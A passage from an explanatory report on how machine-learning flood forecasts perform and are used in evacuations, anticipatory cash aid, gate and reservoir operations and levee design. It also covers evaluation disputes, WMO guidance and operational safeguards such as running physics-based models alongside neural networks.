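Evacuation leaves less room for error. It is expensive and takes many hours, and a flood that comes earlier than forecast is especially dangerous because people may still be on the road when the water arrives. The predicted water height also matters more, because it determines which districts have to leave. The storm results are discouraging for both timing and height. The hourly hybrid's peaks were typically wrong by several hours, and in Hurricane Idalia the corrected surge forecast for Cedar Key did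 not show major flooding until less than a day beforehand.

In the first comparison with a working forecast centre, human forecasters did better than machine-learning models. *The Value of Forecasters-in-the-Loop in Real-Time Flood Forecasting* (Tran, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared the models with the California Nevada River Forecast Center, whose forecasters run hydrological models and adjust the results. The test covered 50 locations from 2012 to 2022 and lead times from 1 to 96 hours, according to Eos' *Keeping humans in the loop improves flood forecasting*.

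The human forecasters generally did better than the machine-learning models on both river flow and flood alerts, even when the forecasters used biased weather forecasts and the models were given the weather that actually occurred. The models could be better at very short lead times, but their accuracy declined quickly as lead time increased. Tran and colleagues credit the forecasters' expertise with keeping their forecasts reliable when the predicted rain was wrong.

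That is strong evidence against replacing an experienced forecast centre with a network, but much weaker evidence about countries without such a centre. It doesn't show how well the same forecasters would do if they could also consult a network.

Machine learning looks better when compared with a model that no forecaster has adjusted. The University of Michigan's *AI increases accuracy of National Water Model flood predictions* (2025) reports that adding an AI model that corrects errors made the National Water Model's flood predictions four to six times more accurate. The article names as experts Vinh Ngoc Tran and Valeriy Ivanov, who worked on the California comparison. The two results are compatible because the benchmark in the Michigan article was a model on its own, while the benchmark in the California comparison was a model with a forecaster.

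South Korea already uses AI in live flood forecasting. According to *Smart Hydrology* (2026), the record of a World Meteorological Organization session, an AI model detects the first threat of a flood, and forecasters then run a physics-based model to verify the forecast and identify the likely impacts. This protects well against false alarms, but less well against floods the AI model misses, unless forecasters also run the physics-based model when the AI model has found nothing.

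Other agencies are still testing these models. In June 2026, Google released the code for both versions of its river model so that agencies can train it on their own records without giving up control of the data. In *The next chapter in flood resilience*, Nearing and Cohen (2026) describe tests with the Czech Hydrometeorological Institute, which wrote an adapter that runs the model inside Delft-FEWS, a common platform for operational flood forecasting. They report that the model's forecasts were comparable to those of locally calibrated conceptual models, but they give no scores and don't say whether the institute bases public warnings on the model.

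Dublin is at an earlier stage. In November 2026 the city announced a pilot of an AI system that could warn of major floods 13 to 21 hours ahead (Costa, 2026, *New AI early warning system for major floods to pilot in Dublin*). That would be enough time to close roads and send out crews, but the pilot may well end without a major flood to test the system.

### Releasing aid early

Aid organisations increasingly pay out money before a flood instead of after it. They agree in advance on a forecast threshold, or trigger, and release the funds when a forecast exceeds it. The exact height of the flood matters little, but the money has to arrive in time for people to use it. False alarms do less harm than in other uses of flood forecasts, because a poor family can still use the cash if the river doesn't flood.

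Sending aid before a flood is the best-documented use of neural flood forecasts. *Advanced Flood Hub features for aid organizations and governments* (Diaz and Royz, 2025) describes projects in Nigeria in 2024, funded by Google's charitable arm. The charity GiveDirectly used Google's forecasts to time cash payments on the Niger, and the International Rescue Committee included them in the trigger that released cash to 3,000 households in Adamawa State, on the Benue. Families received money at least five to seven days before the peak. In Bangladesh, GiveDirectly used the forecasts to choose individual villages, whereas triggers normally cover whole districts.

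Diaz and Royz, who both work for Google, do not report how many false triggers or missed floods there were. The projects therefore show that the forecasts can be used in an aid programme, but not how often they would fail in one.

Larger programmes combine forecasts from several sources. The Nigerian Red Cross activated its flood protocol in September 2024 after comparing forecasts from GloFAS, the national meteorological agency, the International Rescue Committee and others, according to IFRC, the international Red Cross federation. In July 2025, Nigeria's government and humanitarian agencies approved a joint framework for the Benue, with thresholds based on GloFAS and Google's Flood Hub. It was triggered that September and released US$7 million, according to Anticipation Hub (2025). Another Anticipation Hub report says the national hydrological and meteorological agencies confirmed the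 forecasts.

It isn't clear how much the neural forecast contributed to that decision. The account from the UN's World Food Programme (WFP) cites only GloFAS, which had forecast at least 3,132 cubic metres per second at Wuroboki within five days. The account also gives the framework's critical lead time as 14 to 20 days before flooding, and neither Google's model nor AIFL forecasts that far ahead.

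In Mali, such forecasts could replace the current trigger in the Red Cross protocol. That trigger uses water levels measured upstream and the time the flood takes to travel down the river, which gives at most four days' notice. Kuipers, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the riverine flood forecast skill of GloFAS and Google Flood Hub*, compared it with both global systems, using river measurements and records of flood damage. The two systems had similar skill in areas that flood often. The full version of the study suggests that the protocol could work with seven days' notice and cover a larger area.

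However, frequent floods are the easy case, and Kuipers and colleagues caution that poor damage records limit their assessment. Extending Mali's protocol is still a proposal, and the trigger in the version they studied depended on a gauge.

### Operating gates and pumps

In flat coastal country, operators open gates and run pumps to make room in the canals before a storm. The timing of the forecast peak matters most, because the canals can't drain by gravity while the sea is high. If the forecast is six hours off, a peak expected at low tide can arrive at high tide. Height matters too, because a few tens of centimetres may determine whether a neighbourhood floods.

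Researchers at Florida International University have trained neural networks to plan these operations. *FIDLAR* (2024) describes a system of two networks. The Flood Manager proposes a schedule for releasing water before the storm, and the Flood Evaluator assesses it. The researchers train the Evaluator first, then use it to train the Manager. The training procedure calculates how each change in the schedule would alter the Evaluator's assessment and adjusts the Manager's weights accordingly.

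The researchers tested the system on a flood-prone part of coastal South Florida. They argue that the usual alternative, fixed rules based on operators' experience, tends to release too much water or too little. A companion paper, *The Power of Explainability in Forecast-Informed Deep Learning Models for Flood Mitigation* (2023), used hourly records from 2010 to 2020 for a tidal river system that runs through Miami, and aimed to prevent flooding at four points.

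Both papers report experiments, and neither describes a network operating real gates. Because the Manager learns from the Evaluator, any fault in the Evaluator passes into the schedules. If the Evaluator underestimates water levels in an extreme storm, the Manager will learn to schedule releases that are too small.

The Evaluator can also learn the wrong effect of opening gates from past records. Operators open gates when the water is high, so open gates and high water often occur together in the data. A network could learn that association without learning that opening the gates lowers the water. A physics-based model of the canals doesn't learn from this correlation, so it would be sensible to run each proposed schedule through one before trying it on a real canal.

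### Lowering a reservoir before a storm

Dam operators need to know the total volume of incoming water more than the hour of the peak. Releasing too little may let the reservoir fill before the flood has passed, while releasing too much loses water that a city or its farms may need later.

Underestimating the runoff into a reservoir can raise the flood peak downstream. Suppose 120 mm runs off a 500-square-kilometre catchment above a dam, a total of 60 million cubic metres. If the forecast is 80 mm of runoff, the operators free up space for only 40 million. The other 20 million has to go over the spillway, and if that takes ten hours, it adds about 560 cubic metres per second to the river below.

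Emptying a reservoir also takes days. An extra release of 500 cubic metres per second frees about 11 million cubic metres of storage in six hours and 130 million in three days. The decision to release water therefore depends on forecast rain, at lead times where the weather forecast accounts for much of the error in the flood forecast.

In August 2020, areas below South Korea's Yongdam, Seomjin River and Hapcheon dams flooded severely. Kim, of *Asia Economy*, reported a legislator's finding that K-water, the state dam operator, had missed its chance to release water early. Its monthly plan had predicted very little rain until late August, and any river model would have carried this error into its flow forecast. The government has since planned hourly AI rain forecasts for dam catchments, according to Financial News (2025). These would extend six hours ahead, which would help operators set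 gates during a storm but leave little time to empty a reservoir before one.

Some dam operators consult machine-learning models. In Ningbo, in eastern China, an AI model uses rain forecasts and water levels to update its advice on reservoir releases every five minutes, and dispatchers then adjust the releases, according to *Chinese cities turn to AI forecasts, smart radar networks* (2026), a report in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times. The model computes a flood-control scenario in five to ten seconds, compared with five to ten minutes for the older method. The report gives no accuracy figures.

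In the United States, the Bureau of Reclamation, which runs many western dams, has adopted a commercial machine-learning forecast of reservoir inflow. *Integration and Evaluation of Operational Machine Learning Hydrological Forecasts in Reclamation Regions*, by Read, Frans and colleagues, lists flood control at Folsom Lake in California among the forecast's operational uses. Read works for the company that sells the forecast, so an independent evaluation during a large flood would be more convincing.

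### Sizing a levee or spillway

An engineer sizing a levee needs to know how large a flood to expect over the life of the structure, not on a particular day, so the height of the rarest floods matters most and their timing is irrelevant.

The Swiss experiments with artificial storms rule out using an ordinary LSTM to estimate design floods, because its estimates could never exceed the ceiling on its forecasts.

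Even a moderate underestimate has lasting effects on a levee, because the levee stays at the height it was built, whereas forecasters can correct a bias in their warnings within a season. On the made-up river from the scoring examples, the 100-year flood is 117 mm, and a levee built for that flood has a 39% chance of being exceeded at least once in 50 years. If a model puts the 100-year flood at 100 mm, about 15% too low, a levee built for that estimate has a 69% chance of being exceeded over the same period.

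AI may still help where records are short. Ashcroft's group has used an AI method to generate hundreds of simulated seasons for the Elbe basin, to supplement the few decades of real measurements (Ashcroft, *Response to reviewers*). A thousand simulated years should contain about ten 100-year floods. But if the simulated rain is too light in the heaviest storms, all ten floods will be too small, and simulating more years won't correct the error.

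### Is a poor forecast better than none?

Li and colleagues propose four stages for a model that people will rely on: developing it by good practice, evaluating it, testing it where it will be used, and only then deploying it. Independent reviewers should check every stage. The evaluation should use scores that match the intended decision and show how much those scores depend on choices such as the threshold. It should also compare the model with the best system already in use in that location and, where possible, with continental systems such as GEOGLOWS.

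They conclude that Google's published evidence was not enough to show that its first global model was ready. They worry that people in poorer countries will base evacuations on the model's forecasts. They say their criticism concerns the evaluation, not the LSTM, and they do not oppose neural networks in general.

Many places have nothing better than these forecasts, and those without a local model can't test the forecasts against one. Miles Murray of the International Rescue Committee told Diaz and Royz that northern Kenya previously had no flood forecast data and now has dozens of forecast points.

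The cost-loss rule helps to decide between these positions. A yes-or-no alert is worth acting on if its precision, the probability that a flood follows the alert, is higher than $C/L$. Suppose a region has 100 floods of the 10-year size, and early action avoids a loss of €500,000 per flood. With the stricter scores that Li and colleagues calculated, Google's first model would predict six of the floods and issue about 80 false alarms.

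| Cost of acting once | Total cost of acting | Loss avoided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| €20,000 | €1.7 million | €3 million | gain of €1.3 million |
| €50,000 | €4.3 million | €3 million | loss of €1.3 million |

Under Google's scoring rules, the model would predict 34 of the 100 floods, and even the €50,000 action would bring a large gain. The right scoring rule depends on the decision. Google's rules allow a timing error of two days, which is reasonable for cash payments because they are still useful two days early or late. The same allowance is too loose for evacuations, since evacuating people two days after the flood is useless.

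The other condition is that people keep taking the precautions they took before, so that the 94 floods without an alert do no more damage than they would have without the forecast. If villagers used to post lookouts upstream and caught 20 floods in 100 that way, but stop because they now trust a website, the region is worse off. An imperfect forecast is therefore better than none when it adds to existing precautions, triggers inexpensive actions, and comes with a clear statement that a flood can happen without an alert.

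### What official bodies advise

According to WMO's *Artificial intelligence*, AI products need rigorous verification before operational use, and human experts remain responsible for evaluating their output and interpreting the uncertainty. The agency warns that AI models may do less well in rare events and in regions with few observations. It does not specify a minimum score. It has issued guidelines on verifying hydrological forecasts, but its expert bodies are still developing ways to compare AI, physics-based and hybrid systems.

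The position on who may issue warnings is firmer. In October 2025 the World Meteorological Congress approved technical regulations on early warning services, intended to support the national services' authority to issue warnings and to anchor it in national law (WMO, *World Meteorological Congress endorses actions to promote AI for forecasts and warnings*). The Congress also called on public bodies, companies and universities to work together on AI, while stressing the "single official and authoritative voice" of the national services (WMO, 2025). Under that principle, a site such as Flood Hub can inform a national service but not replace it.

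Two WMO pilots address how such forecasts might enter official use. In one, WMO worked with Google and the national services of the Czech Republic, Nigeria, Uruguay and Viet Nam to explore machine learning for river forecasts in different climates. In the other, WMO is examining whether global flood forecasts from companies and universities can join its official forecasting system, and what formats and verification they would need.

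### Safeguards

The most useful safeguard is to run a process-based or conceptual model alongside the network, as in South Korea. If each model missed half of all floods independently, the two together would miss only a quarter. In practice their misses overlap more than that, because both models usually receive the same predicted rain. Giving them rain forecasts from different weather models would reduce the overlap.

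Neural networks tend to forecast flood peaks too low. When the models disagree, a high forecast from the network is therefore a good reason to look more closely, but a low one is a poor reason to cancel a warning. A simple rule would be to use the network's forecasts to raise alerts but never to withdraw them.

Before relying on a network, an agency can run it on live weather forecasts for a few seasons without publishing the results. Forecasters in Malawi are making a similar comparison between an AI weather model's forecasts and their existing ones. A trial on a single river is unlikely to include a rare flood, but a trial on 200 rivers should include about 20 floods of the 10-year size each year. One storm may cause most of them, however. The agency can also use archived weather forecasts to test the network on past years.

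Human review needs time and skill. Eos distinguishes forecasters who adjust every forecast from those who supervise an automatic system and intervene only when necessary. The California result supports having forecasters adjust every forecast. Supervision alone may fail in a flash flood, when the river can rise within hours at night and the supervisor has to notice that a forecast that looks normal is wrong.

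Finally, an agency needs a rule for when to stop using the network. It could reasonably do so when rain exceeds the largest amount in the training data, a gauge or weather feed fails, or the river is already higher than forecast. The fallback should work without the network, as would the process-based model or a trigger like Mali's, based on upstream water levels. Operators should practise the switch before the flood season, because a hurricane may cause all three conditions on the same night.
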